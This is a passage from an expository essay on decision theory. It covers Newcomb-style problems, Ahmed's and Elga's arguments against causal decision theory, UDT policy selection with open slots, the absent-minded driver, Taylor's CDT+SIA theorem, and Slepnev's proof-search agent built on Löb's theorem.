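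Nesov's argument requires something close to the weak thesis, since his agent must not have proved which action it will take. It doesn't require the strong thesis. UDT doesn't either, because M doesn't have to assign a probability to the output itself. Rabinowicz makes the same point about evidential decision theory, which can use the probabilities of consequences given acts even if the acts themselves have no probabilities.

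The strong thesis does spread from acts to anything connected with them, though. Take a Newcomb predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. If you think the opaque box is full with probability 0.7, the probability calculus commits you to a probability of taking one box of

$$\frac{0.7-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.75$$

If you can't assign a probability to your act, you can't assign one to the box's contents either, or to what the world program returns.

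Levi's argument for the strong thesis begins with a bet. Suppose you are choosing between option a, worth 10 to you, and option b, worth 4, and somebody offers you a bet that pays 6 if you choose a. Even if the bet costs 6, taking it and choosing a is worth 10, as much as any other combination of bet and option. You should therefore be willing to pay the full 6. If your probabilities match the prices you would pay, you must be certain that you will choose a. But Levi holds that an option you are certain not to take isn't open to you. That leaves a as your only option, with nothing for you to rule out using the theory of rational choice.

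Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that you would accept the bet together with a. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. But Rabinowicz accepts that we can't have ordinary betting rates for our present options, since the offer of a bet gives us a new reason to act and so changes the probability it was supposed to measure. He concludes that probabilities aren't always reflected in betting rates. A deliberator can still use them, for instance to identify unlikely options that aren't worth much thought.

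In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replies that his agent controls both the bet and the act, so she doesn't have the motorist's kind of doubts. He argues that probabilities assigned to one's own options can't function as probabilities in the decision at hand, and that using them to calculate expected values would make the principles of choice empty. He says he doesn't think it incoherent to assign them.

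The thesis is still disputed. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects many of the main arguments for it, while Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend what they consider its valid core and attribute some of the disagreement to terminology.

Levi's worry about emptiness resembles Slepnev's. An agent who is certain to do the best thing has only one option, just as a constant program has only one history. Levi's remedy is to keep the agent's belief about what they will do out of their deliberation, but an observer can still hold that belief. Rabinowicz describes the view he is criticising as one on which an observer can predict what I will do and I can't. So even if Levi is right, the agent has several options only from their own point of view, not from the observer's.

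Two further sources support Nesov's idea that an agent can settle a statement it can't infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Joyce's principle that a deliberator who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to her existing evidence about them. Her decision gives her new evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) likewise holds that deciding gives you a view of your future based on your reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely.

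### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed used the difficulty of holding both the past and the laws fixed to construct a bet that seems to count against causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she must either raise or lower her hand. Her winnings depend on whether the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

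| | The past determines lowering | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC. Let q be her probability that the past determines lowering. The causal decision theorist holds q fixed for both acts, so raising is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1 dollars and lowering is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. Raising is therefore worth $9 more, whatever q is.

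But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, the past didn't determine that she would lower it, so she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, the past did determine it, so she wins $1. Causal decision theory recommends the certain loss over the certain gain. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and take a dollar from her each time.

Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist has to include the two $10 entries in the table, despite the objection that determinism rules them out. On the standard account of counterfactuals, the nearest world where Suzie acts differently has the same distant past as ours, but a small violation of our laws occurs shortly before her choice. So if there is some chance that the past determines that she lowers her hand, there is the same chance that she would win $10 by raising it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about a related bet on the laws but not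 about the bet on the past.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that no small repair will help. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was one that, given D, entails that you now raise your hand. Elga considers every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that you take it, which covers evidential decision theory and most versions of causal decision theory. Such a theory needs these probabilities:

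| On the supposition that you | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raise your hand | a | 0 | b | c |
| don't raise it | 0 | e | d | f |

The zeros are there because D and H together entail raising, and D without H entails not raising.

Suppose you care only about endorsing the truth, and that raising your hand endorses D while not raising it denies D. Surely you should endorse D. Raising your hand is right with probability a, and not raising it is right with probability d + f, so endorsing D is the better choice only if a > d + f.

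In another problem with the same probabilities, you gain a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T if you don't raise your hand. This has the form of Newcomb's problem, where H being true corresponds to the box being full, so a causal decision theorist should not raise her hand. That requires M(a + b) < (M + T)d + T(e + f), which simplifies to a + b − d < T/M. This must hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b ≤ d, and since b can't be negative, a ≤ d. But the first problem required a > d + f, which implies a > d because f can't be negative, so no probabilities satisfy both requirements.

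Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the algebra but questions whether the two problems must have the same probabilities. As you deliberate, you become more confident about what you will do, and therefore about what a good predictor predicted. If the problems have different payoffs, deliberation can shift your probabilities in different directions, even if they start out the same.

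In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw you staying, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw you going. If you start 75 per cent confident of staying, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. You lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken, until you are certain of it. In a separate problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw you staying, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is always worth $5 more, so you go, and on the way you become confident that she foresaw it. You started both problems with the same probabilities but finished with different ones. Fusco takes Elga's proof to rule out a shared final set of probabilities, when the case against causal decision theory requires it to rule out a shared initial set.

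This defence depends on giving probabilities to your own acts and letting them guide you, which Spohn and Levi reject. It also doesn't help an outsider like Fred, who is already certain what you will do and so has no probabilities left to adjust.

### How far the parallel goes

Newcomb's problem, written as a constant program, resembles Suzie's bet in that the choice looks different depending on whether we count combinations that can't occur. If the predictor is perfect, nobody who takes both boxes finds the opaque one full and nobody who takes only the opaque box finds it empty, just as neither of Suzie's two $10 entries can be reached. A UDT agent whose M gives such combinations no weight would lower its hand in Suzie's bet and win the dollar.

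Suzie's case differs from that of a constant program once we remove those combinations. Elga describes a proposal by Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, to leave out pairings of acts and causal hypotheses that conflict with the laws. This leaves Suzie with a loss of $1 for raising and a gain of $1 for lowering, so she still has two acts to compare. If we remove everything that conflicts with the code of a constant program, only one act remains. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers another solution, adding impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. That could in principle cover constant programs too, but we would need to know which impossible worlds to consult if we suppose that S returns something it doesn't.

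Suzie has two entries left because she doesn't know which past is the real one. Under the actual laws, some pasts lead to a raised hand and others to a lowered hand, and all are logically consistent. UDT would treat each complete past, together with the laws, as a separate constant program with its own weight. But S is deterministic, so if it receives the same input X in all these programs, it returns the same output. The programs where the hand goes up and those where it goes down therefore can't all contain S running on X. Some must contain a different agent, or the same agent with different evidence. So not knowing the past doesn't give a UDT agent any options. The only possible source left is its ignorance of what S returns on X, which an outsider who has run S doesn't share.

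## Leaving an open slot for a policy

Someone who has run S knows what it returns, and that leaves them with one history and nothing to compare it with. They can get more histories by cutting S out of the world program and running the rest with something else in its place. Let Wᵢ be the world program Pᵢ with blanks where the agent's code was, and let Wᵢ[π] be the complete program that results from filling every blank with the policy π. If pᵢ is the weight of program i and H gives the history of a complete program, the objective is

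$$V(\pi)=\sum_i p_i\,U\big(H(W_i[\pi])\big)$$

Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a copy of the agent has two blanks, one in the predictor and one where the agent takes the boxes. V is 1,000,000 for "one box" and 1,000 for "two boxes". The weights and the utility function are still fixed, but W now has a parameter, so it isn't a constant program, and V is a proper objective with two alternatives.

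This is the problem an engineer faces before writing the agent. The agent can also solve it if its designer gives it the programs with their blanks. Like UDT1.1, it finds the best policy π* and follows it. As long as only the agent's behaviour matters, the actual world program, which contains S, then runs as W[π*] would. The other programs W[π] never run. They are different programs rather than alternative histories of the actual one, just as 18 × 23 is a different calculation rather than another value of 17 × 23. We compare them because a designer could have produced any of them.

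### Why the blank takes a whole policy

Dai moved from outputs to policies because of a puzzle about copies. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Suppose you are an agent that picks one output at a time, and your input is "1". You need to know what choosing A on "1" implies about S's choice on "2". If it implies that S also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that S chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that S chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that S chooses A, and both options look worth $10. Either way, you are indifferent, so you might as well choose A. The other copy reasons the same way on "2" and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

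An agent that chooses a policy has four to compare:

| On "1" | On "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The bottom two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same search, so if the code always takes the first of the best policies on its list, both choose "A on 1, B on 2" and each gives the output that policy assigns to its own input. The rule for ties has to be part of the shared code, because if each copy tossed its own coin to choose between the two good policies, they would fail half the time.

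McAllister wrote down a mathematical intuition M for this puzzle that made the copies succeed one output at a time. His M works, but whoever writes it has to know beforehand which copy should choose what. Dai agreed that the puzzle itself is easy. It interested him because an agent couldn't solve it just by considering how its instances are correlated.

The repair relies on both copies having the same code and preferences. If the other player is a different agent with its own aims, it stays in W as part of the environment, and there is no joint policy to put in the blank. Dai had hoped that agents that each account for logical correlations might reach good and fair outcomes in general. After finding a failure with only one player, he thought the general problem might be unsolvable.

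### The absent-minded driver

Policies can also be random, and a problem about a forgetful driver shows why a random one might be better. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the problem to economists. The driver comes to an intersection X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to a second intersection, Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. He can't tell X from Y, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

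His input is the same at both intersections, so a deterministic policy gives the same output at both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The 4 is out of reach unless he randomises. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets 4 with probability p(1 − p) and 1 with probability p², so

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V is 4/3. Dai discusses the problem using these payoffs in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, after a paper by three game theorists.

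S is deterministic, so it can't toss a coin at the intersections. Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* solves this by having the world program pass S an arbitrary number with each call. If S returns "exit" on a third of the possible numbers and "continue" on the rest, its average payoff over all pairs of numbers is 4/3. This again gives us a deterministic policy and a list of constant programs, one for each pair.

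Piccione and Rubinstein were puzzled by what happens once the driver is on the road. Suppose he planned to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips out of three, so at an intersection he might give X a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), which is 3/5. Starting from X he can expect 4p − 3p², and starting from Y he can expect 4 − 3p. He might therefore try to maximise

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac{2}{5}(4-3p)$$

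The maximum is at p = 1/3. He has learned only what he expected to learn, yet he now wants to abandon the best plan.

*The Absent-Minded Driver* by Aumann, Hart and Perry, the source of Dai's version, replies that the driver's considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ, but without paradox or inconsistency. One error in the calculation above is that it varies p at both intersections while holding the probability of being at X at 3/5, although that probability depends on p. If that probability varies too, the maximum moves to about 0.53 rather than back to 2/3.

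The driver gets 2/3 if he decides only for the intersection he is at, and takes it as given that he follows the plan at the other one. Call the weight of each intersection the expected number of times he reaches it, which is 1 for X and p for Y. From X, continuing is worth 4 − 3p and exiting is worth 0. From Y, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. The weighted totals are

$$\text{continue: } (4-3p)+p=4-2p\qquad\text{exit: } 4p$$

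These are equal at p = 2/3, so neither action is better and he has no reason to depart from the plan.

### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor generalised this in 2016. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* considers an environment with a set of states, some of them terminal, and a utility for each terminal state. In every other state, the agent sees an observation and takes an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. "Memoryless" means that the policy can use only the current observation, and "Cartesian" means that a clean boundary separates the agent from the environment. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps to a terminal state is finite from any state and under any policy.

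Let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under a policy π, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in s and following π from then on. Taylor calls π locally optimal if, whenever π takes action a on observation o with positive probability, a maximises

$$\sum_{s\text{ showing }o}F(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

This is causal decision theory (CDT) in which you guess where you are by weighting each state according to how often you expect to be in it. Philosophers call this weighting rule the self-indication assumption (SIA). Taylor proved that every policy with the highest V is locally optimal.

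The proof takes a small step away from π. Suppose that on observation o the agent moves a tiny amount of probability ε from action a to action b. V changes by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s\text{ showing }o}F(s)\,\big[Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the sum is positive, the change improves π, so π wasn't a best policy. A best policy is therefore locally optimal, meaning that no such change would improve it.

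Oddly, the theorem implies that a CDT agent who accepts SIA takes one box in Newcomb's problem if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. There are then two states with the same observation, one inside the prediction and one in front of the real boxes. The agent visits each once, so it gives each a probability of one half. Inside the prediction, taking one box causes the opaque box to contain $1,000,000. In front of the real boxes, taking both causes a gain of $1,000. Since the states are equally likely and the first gain is much larger, taking one box has the higher expected value.

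The converse of the theorem is false. If the driver gets 1 for exiting at X, 0 for exiting at Y and 2 for continuing twice, then V(p) = 1 − p + 2p², and the best policy is always to continue, which is worth 2. But always exiting is also locally optimal. A driver who follows that policy knows that he is at X, since he never gets any further, and if he continued just this once, he would exit at Y and get 0 instead of 1. Even p = 1/4, the worst policy of all with a value of 0.875, passes the local test. Choosing the whole policy at once avoids these mistakes because it compares distant policies directly, while the local test considers only small departures.

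Comments under the post qualify the result further. Evidential decision theory has a similar local test, but it uses a different rule for self-location and assumes that the agent's instances are linked only when they have the same observation. Another commenter pointed out that a policy with a lower V can look better than the best policy to an agent who has already made an observation, and thought this was essentially the old disagreement about whether to pay in counterfactual mugging.

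Taylor also had to specify in advance where the agent is. Translating Newcomb's problem into such an environment, for example, requires marking Omega's simulation as a copy of the agent. Taylor didn't know how to extend the analysis to settings without a clear boundary around the agent.

### When there is a best policy

Maximising V requires that V have a maximum. If there are finitely many inputs and outputs, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them is at least as good as the rest. There are infinitely many random policies, but each is a finite list of probabilities between 0 and 1. If V varies continuously with those probabilities, it has a maximum by the extreme value theorem. The driver's V is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous. The same is true whenever the world program calls the policy a limited number of times and uses its answers only to branch.

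A problem with infinitely many possible outputs may not have a best policy. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number n and gets 1 − 1/n. Naming n + 1 always gets more than naming n, so no number is best.

If there are infinitely many inputs, a finite set of outputs isn't enough to guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose the agent sees the date each day and can press a button or wait. Pressing for the first time on day n pays 1 − 1/n, and never pressing pays 0. Whatever day the agent first presses, pressing a day later would pay more, so no policy is optimal. The payoff isn't continuous, because policies that press later and later agree with "never press" for longer and longer, and their payoffs approach 1, but "never press" pays 0.

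In cases like these no policy is best, so a designer has to settle for one within some small margin of the upper limit. That is a good engineering answer, but an agent that searches for the best policy before acting will never act.

### Choosing the program

So far the blank takes a policy, which is a table of outputs for inputs. But an engineer installs a program, which takes time to run, occupies memory and exists as text that somebody might read. Two programs can implement the same policy and fare differently. A chess program that finds the right move after the clock has run out loses to one that finds a decent move in time.

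Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian based their 1995 definition of rationality on this. They fix a machine and a class of environments, and ask which program gets the highest expected utility on that machine in those environments. They call such a program bounded optimal. It may often choose worse actions than a perfect reasoner would, but no other program on the same machine has higher expected utility. The objective has the same form as V, with programs in the slot. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a best one exists.

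They still kept the machine apart from the environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this separation in 2012 by letting the environment compute the agent. The environment can also change the agent's code between steps. The designer chooses a starting program, up to some maximum length, to maximise its expected utility given everything that may happen to it later. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also work with an embedded agent, and accept that the environment may modify the agent's algorithm and so cause the agent to take actions it didn't plan.

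Beren Millidge has recently applied program search to functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. FDT is usually formulated in terms of what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, which many readers find obscure. Millidge instead writes the environment as a program that takes a policy program as its argument and returns a utility. FDT then amounts to running the environment on every policy program and keeping the one with the highest utility.

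His version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins calls the policy twice, once for each player. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 20, and the cooperator gets −20. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, and mutual defection gives each −5. The twins run the same policy, so the search only compares 10 for "cooperate" with −5 for "defect". No program in the search makes the twins act differently, so nobody has to reason about that case.

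This version is easier to follow than the original, and it makes functional decision theory look like ordinary maximisation. It also takes the environment's code as given. That code already contains the two calls to the same policy, so the search doesn't have to discover that the players are linked. Millidge says he isn't addressing how an agent would construct such a model.

### Fair problems

If a world program can read the agent's source code, a slot for a policy may not be enough. A computer stores a program as a string of bits, which we can read as a whole number. Suppose a world program pays one dollar if the number for the agent's source code is prime, and nothing otherwise. Then we can't define V(π), because some programs that implement π have prime numbers and others don't.

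A designer who chooses programs can easily win the dollar. About one in 7,000 numbers of 10,000 bits is prime, so she can add harmless comments to her program until its number is prime. Once the agent is running, whether it gets the dollar doesn't depend on anything it does. It can correctly conclude that all its actions are equally good and pick any of them.

People have disagreed about whether this is a decision problem. One way to exclude it is to restrict the theory to fair problems, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do and not on how its code reaches that choice. Newcomb's problem is fair if Omega cares only about which boxes you would take. Counterfactual mugging is also fair, even though its payoff depends on what you would do in a situation that never happens. A world that fines every agent for using UDT is unfair, because an agent that follows the same policy without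 using UDT pays nothing.

For fair problems, it makes no difference whether we rank policies or programs, because all programs with the same policy π get the same score, V(π). But the restriction to fair problems leaves out some real ones. Thinking uses energy and time, and people react to how others make decisions as well as to what they do. We can account for some of this by treating the time of an answer as part of the output, though that doesn't work for the prime-number dollar.

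### The slot is extra information

An open slot gives the outsider the choice variable that Slepnev found missing, but a designer has to create the slot by cutting the right parts out of the world program. Which parts are right can depend on facts that are hard to find in the code.

Nesov's example in *Controlling Constant Programs* is a version of Newcomb's problem that he calls world2():

```
def world2():
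    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

An output of 1 means taking one box and an output of 2 means taking both. The predictor, agent2(), is a separately written program that computes the same output as agent(). If we blank only the agent's call in the last line, the prediction stays where it was while we try out different policies:

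| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| agent2() returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent2() returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one in both rows. But if the agent takes both for that reason, agent2() also returns 2, and the program returns 1,000. If the agent had taken one box, the program would have returned 1,000,000.

A commenter under Nesov's post proposed roughly this procedure. The agent would substitute each of its possible actions for the call to agent(), simulate the world and return the action with the highest payoff. Nesov replied by pointing to world2().

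Nesov thought that telling the agent how its action enters the world could even do harm. In a third version, the world program takes the action as an explicit argument and still calls agent2() for the prediction. The problem is the same as before, but we may be tempted to think that the agent controls the outcome only through that argument. Nesov called this explicit dependence bias. His remedy was to put the agent back into the world program, making it a constant program again, and to forget where the agent was inserted. The agent would then have to work out from the whole program how the outcome depends on its decision.

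Blanking agent2() as well would give the right answer in this example, but we need a rule that tells us to do it. "Blank everything that returns the same output as the agent" won't work. Suppose we replace agent2() with the constant 1, and the agent in fact returns 1. The constant matches the agent's output, so the rule would blank it too. But the opaque box is now full whatever the agent does, and an agent that takes one box gives up $1,000 for nothing. We want to blank the predictor and not the constant, because the predictor would still have matched if the agent had returned 2. That is a logical counterfactual, which the slot was supposed to let us avoid.

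With several inputs, we could require the two programs to agree on all of them. This rules out most accidental matches, but also predictors that are only roughly right, such as one that uses a simplified version of the agent. Such a predictor is neither a copy of the agent nor independent of it, so the designer has to decide how its output would vary with each policy and write that into W.

It is also possible to blank too much, as the puzzle *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* shows. A small version has two programs. Matcher takes one box if told that it is identical to the program Omega used for the prediction, and takes both otherwise. Grabber always takes both. Omega picks one of the two programs at random for the prediction, tells it that the programs are identical, and fills the opaque box if that program would take one box. The program the designer installed is then told whether it really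 is identical to Omega's, and makes the real choice.

| Designer installs | Omega picks Matcher | Omega picks Grabber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Grabber | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 |

The designer can't influence Omega's pick, so she should install Grabber. But if you were the installed program and learned that Omega had run your code on the same input you just received, this would look like the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and it seems you should take one box. The designer and the program disagree about what to do, though each is maximising correctly given the blanks, because the program treats both runs of its code as blanks and the designer leaves only one.

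The causal decision theorist can use an open slot too. He puts it where the agent takes the boxes, leaves none in the predictor, and gets two-boxing. Millidge reads the difference between causal and functional decision theory this way. His causal version of Newcomb's problem adds a line that overrides the agent's choice after Omega's prediction. He says taking both boxes would be right if such overrides were possible and Omega couldn't foresee them. On his reading, the two theories disagree about the environment. But the agent is looking at one constant program, and nothing in it specifies which way to read it.

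Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Leonard Savage's decision theory, which starts from a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. They write that when the environment contains the agent, it isn't clear what these distributions should be. Conditioning on the action gives evidential decision theory, and intervening on it in a causal graph gives causal decision theory. Savage's theory can represent both, so we have to specify which to use. We have to do the same for V, and the positions of the blanks provide that specification.

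The open slot is still useful to an engineer who builds an agent and knows how the predictor works. She can often see where the blanks go, and V is the right objective for her. But the open slot is a poor answer to Slepnev's question, because he asked about an agent that has only the fixed programs, the weights and the utilities.

### One decision or the whole policy

Many philosophers would say that decision theory is about what to do now, given your beliefs and options, while V is about what you would have wanted to install in yourself beforehand. On this view, UDT is right about policies, the older theories are right about acts, and they don't conflict.

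Abram Demski, who has written extensively on UDT, rejects this truce. He calls a belief state together with a set of available actions a decision-point, and he thinks this is too small to be a decision problem. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure, calls it on one or more decision-points, and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function has access to the procedure's outputs but not its source code, so the definition already includes an open slot and something close to fairness.

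His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which you can see that the large box is empty. If a decision problem is just a decision-point, you should obviously take the small box, since you know that the alternative is nothing. Demski's definition makes us ask first how the large box came to be empty, and Omega might use different rules. It might fill the large box if you would leave the small one on seeing the large one *empty*, or if you would leave it on seeing the large one *full*. With $1,000 in the small box and $1,000,000 for the large one, the four policies are worth:

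| If the large box is empty | If it is full | Omega asks about "empty" | Omega asks about "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | leave it | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| leave the small box | take it | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| take the small box | leave it | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| take the small box | take it | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If Omega asks about "empty", the best policy is to leave the small box on seeing the large one empty and take both on seeing it full. An agent with this policy never has to turn down the $1,000, because it always finds the large box full. If Omega asks about "full", the best policy is to leave the small box on seeing the large one full, and what the agent would do on seeing it empty doesn't matter. The two rules have different best policies but the same decision-point. Demski thinks such differences between the rules matter little on most theories. He objects instead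 that a decision-point can't show whether an agent could ever face the situation it describes. Under the first rule, for instance, an agent that would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty never sees it empty.

His definition lets us check this by putting the agent into the slot. In the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, a hidden condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent believes that smokers are more likely to have the condition. But if we fill the slot with causal decision theorists who all smoke, whether or not they have the condition, then smoking is no sign of it among them, and their belief is false for agents like themselves. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a decision procedure by a problem that can't be set up without giving the agents who use it false beliefs.

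He acknowledges that choosing whole policies has a drawback. The problem gives the procedure a state of belief that may no longer contain the original prior. A UDT agent needs that prior to calculate the best policy, so it must supply one itself, and no single prior suits every problem. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the information in the decision-point, which for causal decision theory must include causal information. It is unclear which prior a real agent should use, or which mathematical truths that prior should already include.

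Theories that evaluate acts can also rank policies. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, by Schwarz, points out that every popular decision theory can evaluate merely hypothetical options, including whole plans. He discusses a principle that would make the evaluations of plans and acts agree. Under this principle, you could rationally settle on a plan in advance, sure that you would follow it, exactly when you could rationally carry out each step as it came. An agent who updates violates the principle in counterfactual mugging, because he would gladly settle on paying before the coin toss but won't pay after it. One can conclude either that he is irrational or that the principle is wrong.

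Everitt and colleagues found the same split within evidential decision theory. An agent that acts many times can treat either its next action or its entire policy as evidence about the hidden state of the world. These options give two different theories, both natural extensions of the theory for a single choice. For causal decision theory, they found only one extension.

Demski's last argument starts from how we recognise agents in nature. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent is made up of many parts and decisions that serve shared purposes and mostly don't work against each other. If so, advice that sets one of an agent's decisions against another is bad, even if each piece of it looks sensible from its own decision-point. Demski doesn't think this means every agent must pay Omega. An agent might care only about the world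 in which the coin landed as it actually did, and then its refusal to pay needn't conflict with its other decisions. He says he hasn't fully worked out that part.

This is a reason to evaluate an agent's decisions together. But a naturalist finds an agent in the wild with its code already in place, and Demski admits that nobody can observe what would have happened with a different procedure there. His definition of a decision problem begins with the open slot, which a constant program doesn't have.

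## Deriving the consequences of actions by proof

A constant program has no variable for the agent's choice, so an agent inside it must work out which parts of the program depend on its decision. Nesov wanted the agent to do this by proving moral arguments, and he cited an algorithm by Slepnev that searched for them. Slepnev wrote his email about three months after publishing that algorithm, so he evidently didn't think it had settled what UDT optimises. By December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov had a better version, for which we can say exactly what the agent maximises.

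### Theories, proofs and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of lines, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof line by line, and can eventually find every theorem by searching all possible proofs in order of length. Most of the work described here uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. PA can also prove statements about programs, because we can encode a program and its execution history as numbers. For example, PA proves that a program that multiplies 17 by 23 prints 391.

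A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces a theory that is consistent but unsound.

Write □φ for "PA proves φ", and ⊢ for "proves". LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, state Löb's theorem for any theory that includes PA. For PA itself, it is

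$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA}\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{then } \mathrm{PA}\vdash\varphi$$

We trust that whatever PA proves is true, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only when it also proves φ.

LaVictoire and colleagues apply the theorem to a program they call FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs and can read their code. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks possible at first. By FairBot's code, if PA proves "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", then FairBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. LaVictoire and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. It still holds if different people wrote the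 two FairBots in different programming languages.

### Slepnev's search

Slepnev presented his algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent and the world program are two deterministic functions, agent() and world(). The agent returns a number that stands for an action. The world program calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both functions, including its own. It then does the following:

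1. Search all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
2. Find the theorem with the largest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

Let A be what the agent returns and U what the world program returns, so that U is now a number rather than a utility function. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one box and 2 for both, the agent finds

$$A=1\Rightarrow U=1{,}000{,}000\qquad\qquad A=2\Rightarrow U=1{,}000$$

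and returns 1. Both proofs are easy. If we put 1 in place of each call to agent(), the program returns 1,000,000, and if we put 2, it returns 1,000. The proofs don't depend on how agent() works.

A commenter asked what this adds to replacing the calls with each action in turn and running the program. Slepnev conceded that it adds little, but pointed out that the agent would also detect if world() called a separately written agent2() that provably returned the same value. In this case, which made the open slot awkward, nobody has to mark the predictor as a second blank, because PA can prove that agent() and agent2() agree and derive what the predictor does from what the agent does. If the prediction is a constant that merely happens to match, PA has no such link to use, and the agent correctly takes both boxes.

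The theorem about the action the agent doesn't take has a false "if" clause, so it's not obvious why the agent finds a sensible number for that action. Suppose the agent returns x, and let y be the other action. If the agent had proofs of two different numbers for y, it could combine them to prove that it doesn't return y. Since anything follows from a false "if" clause, it could then prove that returning y yields a billion, and it would return y. But it returns x, so it can't have found two numbers for y, provided the limit on proof length leaves room for the extra steps. The theorem about x has a true "if" clause, so if PA is sound, the agent gets the amount stated in that theorem.

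The agent can't follow this argument itself, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. If the agent could follow it, the agent would have proved that it doesn't return y, which would be disastrous.

Another commenter tried to express the whole problem, including the agent's rule, as three axioms: the agent takes one of the two actions, each action has its known payoff, and the agent never takes an action that leads to less than the other. These imply that the agent doesn't take both boxes. But then "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" is vacuously true, so the third axiom implies that the agent doesn't take one box either, which contradicts the first axiom. Someone, apparently Nesov, replied that the rules connecting arguments to actions shouldn't be part of the theory the agent reasons in. In Slepnev's design, the rule is in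 the agent's code and responds only to proofs the agent has found.

Slepnev thought he had arrived at a workable concept of "could" in a deterministic world. He added that it covers only what an agent could do itself, and that an agent reasoning in the same way about another agent would "fail miserably". A reader pointed out that if the agent finds 5 for one action and 1,000 for the other, the argument shows that it will get 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by acting differently. Outside the algorithm, it isn't clear what "would have got 5" would mean.

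### Five dollars or ten

Slepnev's agent collects every theorem it can find and takes the action whose theorem gives the highest utility. An agent that instead stops at the first theorem for each action can fail at a task much simpler than Newcomb's problem. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program returns the amount it takes.

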